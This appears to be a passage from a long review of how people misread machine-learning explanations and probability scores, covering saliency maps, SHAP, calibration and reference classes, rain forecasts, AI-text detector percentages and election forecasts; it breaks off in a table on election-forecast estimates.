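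P(label | map, image) = P(map | label, image) × P(label | image) / (sum of the same product over both labels)

P(map | label, image) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

P(label | image) is how strongly the reader expects the model to answer with that label before seeing any map. Similarity is 1 when the map on the screen has the same pattern as the reader's own map for that label, and 0 when the two don't overlap. The constant λ sets how quickly a mismatch counts against a label, and the researchers fit it to the data.

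Suppose an image could be a toaster or a quill (the labels come from the experiment, the numbers are invented). Before seeing the map, a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the model chose "toaster" and a 30% chance that it chose "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to what she would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to what she would mark for a quill. With λ = 4, the map is exp(4 × 0.5) = 7.4 times as likely if the model chose "quill" as if it chose "toaster". Her odds on "quill" rise from 0.3/0.7 to about 3.2, which raises its probability from 30% to 76%.

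The theory explains how an accurate map can mislead. If the model recognised the quill from pixels that a person would mark as evidence of a toaster, the map would make her more likely to answer "toaster", and a more accurate map wouldn't help.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 images, 30 of which an image classifier had labelled correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had given each image, 41 of them without a saliency map and 46 with one. Other participants marked the regions they considered important for each label, and these markings served as the "own" maps in the formula. Without a map, people guessed that the classifier had chosen the correct label 73% of the time, although it had mislabelled most of the images. The maps made guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the classifier was wrong and about 3 points less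 accurate when it was right.

The formula's predictions correlated closely with people's answers across images (rank correlation 0.86). Part of that agreement arises because the formula's starting expectations came from participants who had judged the same images. The better evidence is that the full formula predicted answers more accurately than a version that ignored the maps. On 33 of the 89 images, the maps made people worse at predicting the classifier. Yang and colleagues attribute this to poor maps, so these cases can't count as people misreading good maps.

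An earlier study found that saliency maps hurt in the same situation where they helped here. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, told crowdworkers that an algorithm had mislabelled a photograph, gave them the correct label, and asked them to pick the wrong label it had produced from five options. In the first experiment, accuracy was 0.81 without the maps and 0.73 with them, but the two groups saw different images and many workers took part in both. The second experiment showed both groups the same 200 images and put different workers in each, and accuracy was 0.73 without the maps and 0.63 with them.

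The results probably differ because the tasks did. Participants in the study by Yang and colleagues tended to assume that the classifier was right, so seeing a map could correct that assumption. Shen and Huang told participants that the classifier was wrong and drew the four other options at random from about a thousand labels. Participants could often find the answer by picking the option that looked most like the photograph, which is harder when a map blacks out or blurs much of the picture. Consistent with this, one of the largest drops in accuracy, from 0.84 to 0.66, was for cases where the classifier had confused things that look alike.

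Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may have been poor guides to the classifier's behaviour, or that a map is the wrong format for the purpose. The experiment shows that the maps failed these readers, but it can't separate misreading from bad explanations because nobody had established that the maps were accurate.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to believe they understand how a bicycle or a rainbow works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked whether explanations of a model produce the same illusion.

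The participants played private lenders who saw loan requests with a predicted risk of default. The explanations used SHAP, a widely used attribution method. SHAP starts from an average prediction, here 32%, and divides the difference between that average and the actual prediction among the features. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Because features interact, the same fact can have a different effect for another applicant, so a reader who wants the general rule has to work it out from examples.

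The researchers ran a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points:

| Stage | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | (no such stage) |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
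| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Before seeing any explanations, online participants rated their understanding slightly above 4, the rating that meant they understood which features matter more than others. On the eight-question test, they answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly and the supervised group answered 2.85, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing.

People had plainly overestimated what they knew, but it is less clear how much the explanations caused this. The explanations raised the online ratings by only 0.42, and no comparison group took the test without them. Anyone might lower their rating after learning that they got five questions in eight wrong. The classic form of the illusion, in which people lose confidence when they try to explain what they understand, appeared reliably only when participants were supervised.

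People with professional training also misread explanations. Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists and machine-learning engineers using interpretability tools. In Chromik and colleagues' summary, these users took the tools' charts at face value and failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model. Yang and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that practitioners can read false beliefs into an explanation, or draw too little from it when they lack context.

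### Understanding a model and missing its mistakes

Understanding a model correctly does not guarantee better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model predicted a number rather than a class, but the question about readers is the same. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some people also saw the model's formula, while for others the model was a black box. The model used either two features or eight.

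The two-feature formula was easy to learn. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and people who saw it were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature black box did, even though on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

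One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the formula ignores bedrooms, it values this apartment at $700,000 more than the same space with one bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, which is surprising because seeing it should have helped them notice the problem. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

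In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those shown its formula no longer corrected it less than the others did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that looking at each apartment first had helped people notice the odd ones, and that the formula otherwise distracted them. They tested this in the fourth experiment with a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less when there was no message, but the difference was not significant when the message was shown.

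These participants read the formula correctly. They predicted the model's output better than anyone else but estimated the unusual apartment's price less accurately, apparently because they overlooked what was unusual about it. The experiments therefore support the claim that an accurate explanation may not be useful, but they are not evidence that it produces false beliefs about the model. They also suggest simple remedies, such as flagging unusual cases and asking people for their own estimates first.

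### Recent experiments

Explanations have changed since these studies, and many are now fluent text written by language models. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing either a heatmap or a written explanation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from 2025.

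| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation raised their confidence by a modest 0.2 points on a five-point scale, with no gain in accuracy. The sample was small. In a follow-up with 100 people, heatmaps, written explanations and probabilities did not significantly improve on the AI's answer alone, but each group had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

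The same paper contains the best example of explanations helping people. Eighty people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on 60% of the questions. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%, better than the AI alone. They accepted more of its correct answers (89.2% versus 62.5%) and answered correctly more often when it was wrong (47.5% versus 27.5%). Those who saw explanations written by human experts scored 55.5%.

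The participants may have benefited because they could check the argument against the question. They could do this whether or not the explanation described how the model reached its answer, and Cohen and colleagues did not measure whether it did. The success was limited, since people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested explanations that are part of the model. A concept bottleneck model first detects features that people can name, such as a striped chest on a bird, and then computes the label from those features alone. A user can see which concepts the model detected and, in some versions, correct one and watch the label change. The study had 705 participants and a model that was right on eight of every ten items:

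| Support | Fraudulent or legitimate emails | Two species of sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Showing the concepts did not raise overall accuracy significantly above showing the label alone in either task. But when the model misjudged an email, 68% of people who saw fixed concepts still got it right, compared with 55% of those who saw only the label. In the sparrow task, people who changed at least one concept during the experiment reached 86% accuracy, significantly more than the label-only group. However, about a third of those who could change concepts never did, and the ones who did may have been more careful to begin with.

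Participants mostly used the controls as the designers intended. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. Anyone can see in a photograph whether a sparrow's chest is striped, but whether an email conveys "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion. Changing concepts did not improve accuracy on emails. Together with the LSAT result, this suggests that explanations help most when readers can check them against the case itself, but the evidence is limited and the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

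### How often researchers test explanations with people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A narrower search for papers that mentioned testing with people left 253. The team read these, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had run a human study, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

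The true share is almost certainly higher. The narrower search covered only titles and abstracts, and matched only "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It did not include "user study", "participants" or "crowdworkers". The abstracts by Schuff and colleagues, Chromik and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all mention explainable AI and describe studies with people, but all three would count as papers without a human study because none contains a matching phrase.

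The total is also a questionable baseline. A paper that applies a standard attribution method to hospital data can match the first search without proposing a new kind of explanation or claiming that anyone will understand it. A survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated with users. One in five is a more plausible figure for papers that introduce methods. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search is imprecise, but say that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%.

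Their closer reading of the 237 relevant papers does not depend on the size of the total. All of them used a phrase that suggested a test with people, but 109 included no such test. Of the other 128, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many of the tests cannot detect a misreading, because participants only said whether they found the method explainable or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

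## Which cases a probability refers to

A probability of 30% can be read as a share of some set of cases, called the reference class. Forecasts and classifiers rarely specify this class, so the reader has to guess it. A single case belongs to many classes at once. A 60-year-old smoker with a cough can be grouped with other 60-year-olds, other smokers or other patients with coughs, and lung disease is more common in some of these groups than in others. The reference-class problem is the difficulty of deciding which group's frequency to use as this person's probability of lung disease.

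*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients who took it would have one. Many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. He learned this only after he changed his wording, noticed that patients seemed less anxious, and asked how they had understood the original statement.

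### A 30% chance of rain

Most of the experiments on this kind of misreading use weather forecasts. In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. They could choose rain for 30% of the time, rain in 30% of the region, or rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last, under which it may not rain at all. The other two imply that it will certainly rain and that only the time or place is uncertain.

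| City | People | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Chose "days like tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | About two-thirds |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Between a fifth and a third |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Between a fifth and a third |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | Between a fifth and a third |
| Athens | 108 | None | Between a fifth and a third |

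About a quarter of New Yorkers chose "time", which was the most popular answer in all four European cities. Europeans tended to pick "days" as the worst of the three answers, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". When people explained the forecast in their own words, some thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, and others thought the number meant how much rain would fall. A young woman in Athens came close to the intended meaning when she said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them.

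Familiarity with such forecasts explains little of this. Amsterdam had had them for 27 years, and its residents still mostly chose answers other than "days". Across all the cities, people who had been exposed to them for more of their lives chose "days" only slightly more often (a correlation of 0.2). Official explanations may have added to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website described a chance of 30–70% both as "possible" and as rain "in some places", which encourages people to read the percentage as the share of the area that will get rain.

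An earlier American study found that people were instead confused about which place the probability referred to. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. Only 39% chose the official meaning of a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, which is a 30% chance at any one point, such as your house, while 56% chose a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area. The two probabilities can be very different. If a shower hits one of ten districts every day, and each district is equally likely to get it, the chance of rain somewhere is 100% but the chance at your house is 10%.

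Murphy and colleagues concluded that people understand the probability but misunderstand the event it describes. Their evidence for the first claim is weaker than for the second. On one question, 90% of people correctly interpreted a forecast of 80%, but for about half of them the right answer was just "There is an 80% chance of precipitation", which repeats the forecast. When a forecast gave no number and read "precipitation is likely today", only 28% understood it as referring to a single point, so removing the percentage would not have removed the confusion.

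Gigerenzer and colleagues object that even the official definition describes a single event and leaves people to supply a reference class. The disagreement is partly philosophical. Murphy and a colleague argued in 1971 that a forecast of 30% concerns one unique situation and means that the forecaster would be equally happy with three dollars for certain or ten dollars if it rains. If so, the forecast expresses the forecaster's belief and has a complete meaning without any reference class. But one day's weather can't show whether 30% was right. Other people need a whole class of days to check the forecast, and Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that meteorologists measure accuracy this way.

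Some specialists also choose an unintended interpretation. Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020), in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, asked a similar question of a representative sample of 1,004 Germans and 144 trained staff of the German weather service. Among the public, 23% chose the intended answer, while 47% thought the forecast meant rain in 30% of the area. Among the staff, 77% chose the intended answer and 21% chose the area interpretation.

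The area reading is sometimes close to correct. Tom Frame notes on a University of Reading blog that the probability of rain can be closely related to the area that gets wet. If forecasters are certain that scattered showers will cover 30% of a region but have no idea where, every house in the region has a 30% chance of rain, and both readings are correct.

### Naming the reference class

To prevent misreadings, Gigerenzer and colleagues propose adding a sentence to the forecast. It would explain that a 30% chance of rain means at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when meteorologists make this prediction, and that the percentage does not refer to how long, where or how much it will rain.

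Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, tested the general idea, though not this wording, in two studies with 1,337 people in Britain and the United States. Naming the reference class helped only when the forecast also specified the area it covered. People apparently need to know both which days to count and where the rain has to fall on those days.

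The psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues tried the smaller change of adding the chance of no rain to a forecast that gave the chance of rain. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) summarises their three experiments with more than 450 students. In the first, students saw a forecast and answered how much of the time, and over how much of the region, it would rain. The right answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast", and 43% got both right. In the third experiment 52% did, and students made fewer errors when the forecast included the chance of no rain. This wording doesn't name a reference class, but it probably helps because a stated chance of no rain is hard to reconcile with the belief that it will certainly rain somewhere, or for part of the day.

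Some of the misreading in these studies may come from how the correct answer was worded. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) reports that 92 Americans found the correct answer, "30% of the days like tomorrow", harder to understand and imagine than any of the wrong ones. About a third called it absolutely incomprehensible. The researchers then gave another 114 people a different correct answer, that rain will fall "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". An ensemble is a set of computer simulations that differ slightly in their settings. Of those who picked one of the listed answers, 67% chose this one, compared with 53% who had chosen the "days" answer in an earlier study.

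The higher score with the new wording may overstate how many people understood the forecast. In a pilot test, 29% of people thought the ensemble phrase referred to a share of forecasters, which is a common misreading. Since the main study did not list "forecasters" as a separate answer, people with that belief could have chosen the ensemble answer and been counted as correct. On a second question, which avoids this problem, 73% recognised that it might not rain at all. So the share of people who misread a rain forecast is probably smaller than the European surveys suggest, but it is still sizeable.

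Experts interpret "days like tomorrow" differently. Joslyn explains a 20% chance of rain as meaning that it rains on 20% of days with exactly the same atmospheric conditions. Fleischhut and colleagues instead counted "days for which this forecast is issued" as correct. The American Meteorological Society's *Enhancing Weather Information with Probability Forecasts* also groups days by forecast in its definition of reliability, under which rain should fall on about 20% of the occasions when the forecast is 20%. Those occasions might have different atmospheric conditions, such as a humid afternoon in July and a cold morning in November.

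### What calibration guarantees

The same ambiguity affects classifiers, with worse consequences. Calibration means that 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 are positive, not that 70% of patients with the same symptoms are ill. Torabian and Urner call each set of cases with the same score a cell (mathematicians call it a level set). In symbols, for a model f,

cell for 0.7 = {x : f(x) = 0.7}

For a patient with a score of 0.7, this cell is the only reference class that calibration guarantees anything about, and she can't see it. Someone who hears a weather forecast can at least picture days like tomorrow. But two lesions that get 0.7 from a large neural network may look nothing alike, and the screen doesn't describe what they share. Torabian and Urner even call the promise of calibration meaningless to such a user.

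Engineers often can't check a score against other cases with exactly the same score, because a network may give nearly every image a slightly different one. A test set might contain only one image at exactly 0.7. Engineers usually group nearby scores into bins, but errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose half the cases in a bin have a score of 0.66 and 74% of them are positive, while the other half have a score of 0.74 and 66% are positive. The average score is 0.70 and 70% of the cases are positive, so the bin adds nothing to the expected calibration error. Yet both scores are wrong, and they rank the two halves in the wrong order.

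Torabian and Urner propose a measure that compares each score separately with the share of positives in its bin. Here it gives an error of 0.04 instead of zero. The measure detects that individual scores differ from that share, but it does not identify which cases the bin contains.

### Two calibrated models and one patient

Two calibrated models can give the same patient different probabilities, because calibration doesn't determine how a model groups patients. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 100 have a high result on a blood test and 100 have a low one. A disease affects 90 of the patients with a high result and 50 of those with a low one. Model A uses the blood test and gives the two groups probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Model B ignores the test and gives everyone 0.7, because 140 of the 200 patients have the disease.

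| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a high result | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Score for a low result | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Correct labels at a threshold of 0.5 | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Mean squared error | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Model A gives a patient with a low test result a 50% probability of disease, and model B gives her 70%, though both are perfectly calibrated. Model A's figure is the frequency of the disease among patients with her test result, while model B's is the frequency among all patients. Both models classify every patient as ill, but they differ in mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). Model A has the lower error because it separates patients at high risk from those at lower risk.

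Each new measurement can change the patient's probability, so 50% is no more her real probability than 70% is. Suppose a scan divides the 100 patients with a low result into two groups of 50, with 40 people ill in one group and 10 in the other. A third calibrated model that used the scan would give her a probability of either 80% or 20%. If the class becomes so narrow that she is its only member, the frequency is 0 or 1. More information usually makes a probability more useful, but it does not lead to a single correct percentage short of certainty.

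### Five things people want from a calibrated model

Torabian and Urner argue that people who ask for calibration often hope for other properties too, and they define five. One uses the true conditional probability, η(x) = P(Y = 1 | x), which is the share of positives among all cases with exactly the inputs x. This "true" probability depends on which inputs are included. If the blood test is the only input, η is 0.9 or 0.5, and adding the scan changes it.

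1. **Calibration.** In each cell, the share of positives equals the score.
2. **Classification accuracy.** Some threshold turns the scores into labels that are as accurate as any classifier could achieve from the same inputs.
3. **A match with the true conditional probability.** For every case, f(x) = η(x).
4. **Interpretability.** The cells are few, and each one means something to the user.
5. **Monotonicity.** A case with a higher true probability never gets a lower score. In the strict version, it always gets a higher one.

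A calibrated model can be inaccurate, as the model that gives every case 0.5 showed. Even a model that is both calibrated and accurate may not give the true probabilities. Models A and B are both calibrated and have the highest accuracy possible with the blood test alone, but only model A gives the true probabilities. The general proof is similar. If a model gives the true probabilities, we can replace the scores of two cells on the same side of 0.5 with their average, weighted by cell size. The new model is still calibrated and assigns the same labels, but some of its scores are no longer the true probabilities.

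Strict monotonicity closes this gap. Torabian and Urner prove that a model matches the true conditional probability if and only if it is calibrated and strictly monotonic. For one direction, take a model with both properties and look at the cell for 0.7:

- Everyone in the cell has the same true probability, because strict monotonicity would have given people with different true probabilities different scores.
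- The average true probability in the cell is 0.7, because the model is calibrated.
- If the values are all the same and their average is 0.7, each of them is 0.7.

The same reasoning applies to every other cell. Conversely, scores that equal the true probabilities are calibrated and strictly monotonic by definition. Model B is not strictly monotonic because it gives 0.7 both to patients whose true probability is 0.9 and to patients whose true probability is 0.5.

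The theorem identifies what calibration lacks, but it is hard to apply because the true probabilities can't be observed, so nobody can check directly that the scores rank them correctly. Researchers usually use the area under the ROC curve instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.74 for model A and 0.50 for model B, the same as for random scores. A high value is evidence of good ranking but doesn't prove strict monotonicity.

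### A few groups that a user can picture

The theorem concerns the match with the true probability, which a user could have without understanding the cells. To make the cells understandable, Torabian and Urner recommend having few of them and making each one easy to describe. A small decision tree does both. It sorts cases by a short series of questions and gives the same score to every case that reaches the same end point, or leaf. The path to the leaf describes the reference class, so a display could show that "70%" refers to patients over 60 with a high blood test result. Model A is such a tree with only one question.

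Merging cells can make a model less able to distinguish cases, and calibration error does not measure this loss. Torabian and Urner prove that merging two cells and averaging their scores can never increase the calibration error. Suppose a model predicts 1.0 for patients with high blood test results and 0.4 for an equal-sized group with low results, when the true frequencies are 0.9 and 0.5. Its calibration error is 0.10. Merging the two groups gives everyone 0.7 and reduces the error to zero. An engineer who looked only at calibration error would count this as an improvement, but the model can no longer distinguish the patients, and its mean squared error rises from 0.18 to 0.21.

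How much precision a tree loses in practice depends on the data. Torabian and Urner compared a decision tree on 36 datasets with Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a more elaborate tree-based method, the probability calibration tree. They counted how often each one had the best result, including ties:

| Method | Accuracy of labels | Ranking (area under the curve) | Squared error | Expected calibration error |
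|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 22 | 27 | 21 | 7 |
| Isotonic regression | 24 | 28 | 25 | 14 |
| Probability calibration tree | 31 | 32 | 31 | 26 |
| Decision tree | 24 | 19 | 24 | 21 |

The decision tree did about as well as the two standard methods on labels and squared error, and better on calibration error. It did worst on ranking, as expected when many cases share a score. Torabian and Urner consider the loss worth the gain in interpretability. They may be right, but a count of first places doesn't show whether the tree lost by a little or a lot. They also report that the tree did best on their new measure of calibration, but they calculated it for only the two tree-based methods.

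Nobody in these experiments had to read a tree. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people who saw a simple model in full, as a tree or an equation, correctly judged only half of the statements whose truth could be determined from it. People could misread a description of the reference class in the same way. The remedy also suits some inputs better than others. "Over 60 with a high blood test" is easy to picture, but a tree based on individual pixels in a photograph of a mole would have leaves as obscure as the cells of a neural network. Somebody would first have to convert the photograph into features that people can name.

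### Acting on a number without knowing its reference class

Users may not need to picture the reference class. Treating a calibrated 0.7 as the chance of illness when making decisions keeps total harm as low as the score alone allows. A patient can do this without knowing anything about the others who got 0.7, so calling the calibration guarantee meaningless is too strong.

Research on forecasts gives this reply some support. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) reviews experiments in which people made better decisions with numerical probabilities than with a single predicted value, whatever their level of education. In a 2001 study, farmers in Zimbabwe with little or no formal training in mathematics chose crops and then spun a wheel marked with the chances of a wet and a dry year, and their choices improved over repeated rounds.

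The survey in five cities also found that how people interpreted the forecast made only a small difference to what they said they would do. On average, those who understood 30% as a share of days said they would take an umbrella when the chance of rain reached 55.9%. The threshold was 53.5% for those who chose "time" and 50.6% for those who chose "region". In Joslyn's study, however, students who misread the forecast were more likely to say they would take an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket. Still, carrying an unnecessary umbrella is only a minor inconvenience, and neither study observed what people actually did.

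Torabian and Urner worry that a score without an explanation might be worse than no score, because a high number could create a false sense of certainty. They offer no experiment to support this, and the weather research suggests the opposite. But people have years of experience with weather forecasts, and Joslyn and Savelli note that the public already has fairly accurate intuitions about how uncertain forecasts are. Someone using a skin classifier for the first time has no such experience, so the benefits seen with weather forecasts may not carry over.

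The score limits how well even a user who follows the rule perfectly can do. Suppose needless treatment is 1.5 times as harmful as leaving a sick patient untreated, so treatment is worthwhile only above a probability of 60%. With model B, doctors treat all 200 patients, 60 of them needlessly, for a total harm of 60 × 1.5 = 90. With model A, they treat only the patients with a high blood test, 10 of them needlessly, and leave 50 sick patients in the other group untreated, for a total of 10 × 1.5 + 50 = 65. Model B's users read and acted on the number correctly, but they couldn't have known that it was calculated without the blood test.

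The reference class matters most when the user has her own information about the case. A patient with a low blood test result who gets 70% from model B should lower her estimate to 50%. If she gets 50% from model A, she should keep that estimate, because the model has already used the test result and lowering the estimate again would count the same evidence twice. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made this kind of mistake when they treated the AI's prediction as independent of an X-ray that they and the AI had both used. To avoid it, a user needs to know which facts about her the model has used, but she doesn't need a full description of the cell.

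## Probabilities mistaken for amounts, accuracy or proof

Readers can mistake a predicted probability for a measurement of something else, such as how much of an essay a chatbot wrote or how often a model is right. This mistake is more basic than not knowing which patients "70%" covers, because a reader who wonders about that at least knows the number is a probability. The percent sign doesn't help readers tell the difference, since people use it for shares, probabilities and accuracy rates.

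### "40% AI" on two screens

Teachers who suspect that a chatbot wrote a student's essay can run it through a classifier called an AI-text detector. GPTZero and Turnitin, two of the most common detectors in schools, both display an AI percentage, but the companies mean different things by it.

GPTZero's percentage is a predicted probability. The detector has three classes: text written entirely by AI, text written entirely by a person, and a mixture. In an example from GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results*, an article gets 4% for AI, 57% for mixed and 39% for human. The 4% is the chance that AI wrote the whole article, and the company stresses that it is not the share of the text that AI wrote. (A person had written the article and ChatGPT had polished it, so "mixed" was correct.)

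Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines the report's percentage as the amount of qualifying text that probably came from a language model. According to Turnitin's 2023 guide for customers, the software divides a submission into overlapping segments of a few hundred words, scores each sentence from 0 for human to 1 for AI, and averages the scores.

Suppose a student writes six paragraphs of an essay and pastes in four of the same length from a chatbot. A perfect version of Turnitin would display 40%, the share of the text that came from the chatbot. A perfect version of GPTZero would give 100% for "mixed" and 0% for "AI", because AI did not write the whole essay. Suppose GPTZero then gives another essay 40% for "AI" and 60% for "human". If one of those two classes is right, AI wrote either all of that essay or none of it, so 40% cannot be the share it wrote.

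Turnitin averages sentence scores, which can blur the distinction between how much of an essay looks machine-written and how confident the detector is. Unless the software rounds each score first, an essay with four sentences that score 1 and six that score 0 averages 0.4, and so does an essay with ten sentences that each score 0.4. The first essay has four sentences that look machine-written, while the second has only sentences that the detector could not classify confidently. The University of Wisconsin–Superior's guide *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection* warns instructors that a score of 50% does not mean that AI generated exactly half of the text.

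Turnitin also calculates the percentage only from prose in full sentences, leaving out lists, tables, poetry and code. In a report with 1,000 words of prose and 1,000 words of tables and bullet points, 400 flagged words appear as 40%, although they make up 20% of the report.

According to Turnitin's 2023 guide, when its detector attributes 50% of a document to AI, the company is "98% sure" that AI wrote at least half. The guide adds that the true share could be as high as 65%, because the software misses up to 15% of AI-written text. (If it misses 15%, the flagged half is 85% of the AI-written text, so AI wrote about 59% of the document.) The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* turns this one-sided range into a margin of error in both directions, so that a score of 50 could mean anything from 35 to 65.

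A score read as an amount can still be inaccurate. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test in which the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan gave Turnitin 81 essays with known proportions of AI text. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays, but its score was often too high for essays that were 15–40% AI-written and consistently too low for those that were 70–100%. The company replied that the scores did rise with the amount of AI writing, and that artificially mixed essays may differ from what students submit.

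### Whether teachers confuse the two

No study seems to have measured how often teachers mistake a probability for an amount, but there are signs that it happens. GPTZero prints the "NOT" in its warning in capitals. In *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, an article for GPTZero, Adam writes that when a detector has only two classes, a score of 50% could mean either an even chance that AI wrote the text or that AI wrote half of it. He gives this as a reason for adding the "mixed" class. Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view* explains that the company now replaces any score from 1% to 19% with an asterisk because low scores are less reliable and people may misinterpret them.

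The clearest example is in advice to teachers. Edcafe AI's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* describes both detectors' scores as the likelihood that AI wrote a text, but then explains a score of 85% as meaning that 85% of the writing resembles AI patterns. If a company that advises teachers confuses likelihood with amount, some teachers probably do too.

Teachers' responses to the scores are harder to interpret. According to GPTZero, some start investigating at a score of 1–20% and others only at 50%. They may read the score differently, or they may read it the same way and differ in how strict they are. A teacher who reads 15% as an amount may think the student pasted in a paragraph, while one who reads it as a probability would conclude that AI probably did not write the essay. GPTZero published these findings in an article on what AI percentage is "acceptable", a word that suits an amount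 better than a probability.

Even someone who knows what a probability is can misread one when there are three classes. Edward Tian, the head of GPTZero, says in Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) that a score under 50% means the text is more likely to be human than AI-generated. This is always true with two classes, but with three, a document could score 45% for AI, 35% for mixed and 20% for human, which makes AI more likely than human. In an example from GPTZero, the score for "AI" was 4%, but the chance that AI had written at least part of the article was 61%. However, in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), counting "mixed" results as AI use and accepting less confident results together made detectors flag human essays about ten times as often.

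Neither percentage proves cheating. A student may have had permission to use AI, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that a score cannot show how much of the ideas, analysis or effort came from the student. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) adds that most people will read "98% AI-generated" as the chance that AI wrote this particular essay, which nobody can calculate without assuming how common AI-written essays are.

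### Chances of winning and shares of the vote

Election forecasts offer better evidence, because researchers have asked people for both quantities. From the same polls, a forecaster can calculate a candidate's expected share of the vote and her chance of winning. If the errors in the forecast follow a bell curve and there are two candidates,

chance of winning = Φ((expected share − 50) / standard deviation)

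where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, gives the example of a candidate with an expected 52% and a standard deviation of 2 points. She is one standard deviation above a tie, so her chance of winning is Φ(1), or 84%. Newspapers used to report the same poll as 52% with a margin of error of 4 points, and call it a dead heat.

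Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, described an invented Senate race to 4,151 Americans. Some saw the favoured candidate's expected share of the vote, some her chance of winning, and some both. They then estimated both quantities. In the version where she was furthest ahead, the right answers were 55% and 87%:

| Forecast shown | Average estimate of vote share | Average estimate of chance of winning |
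|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

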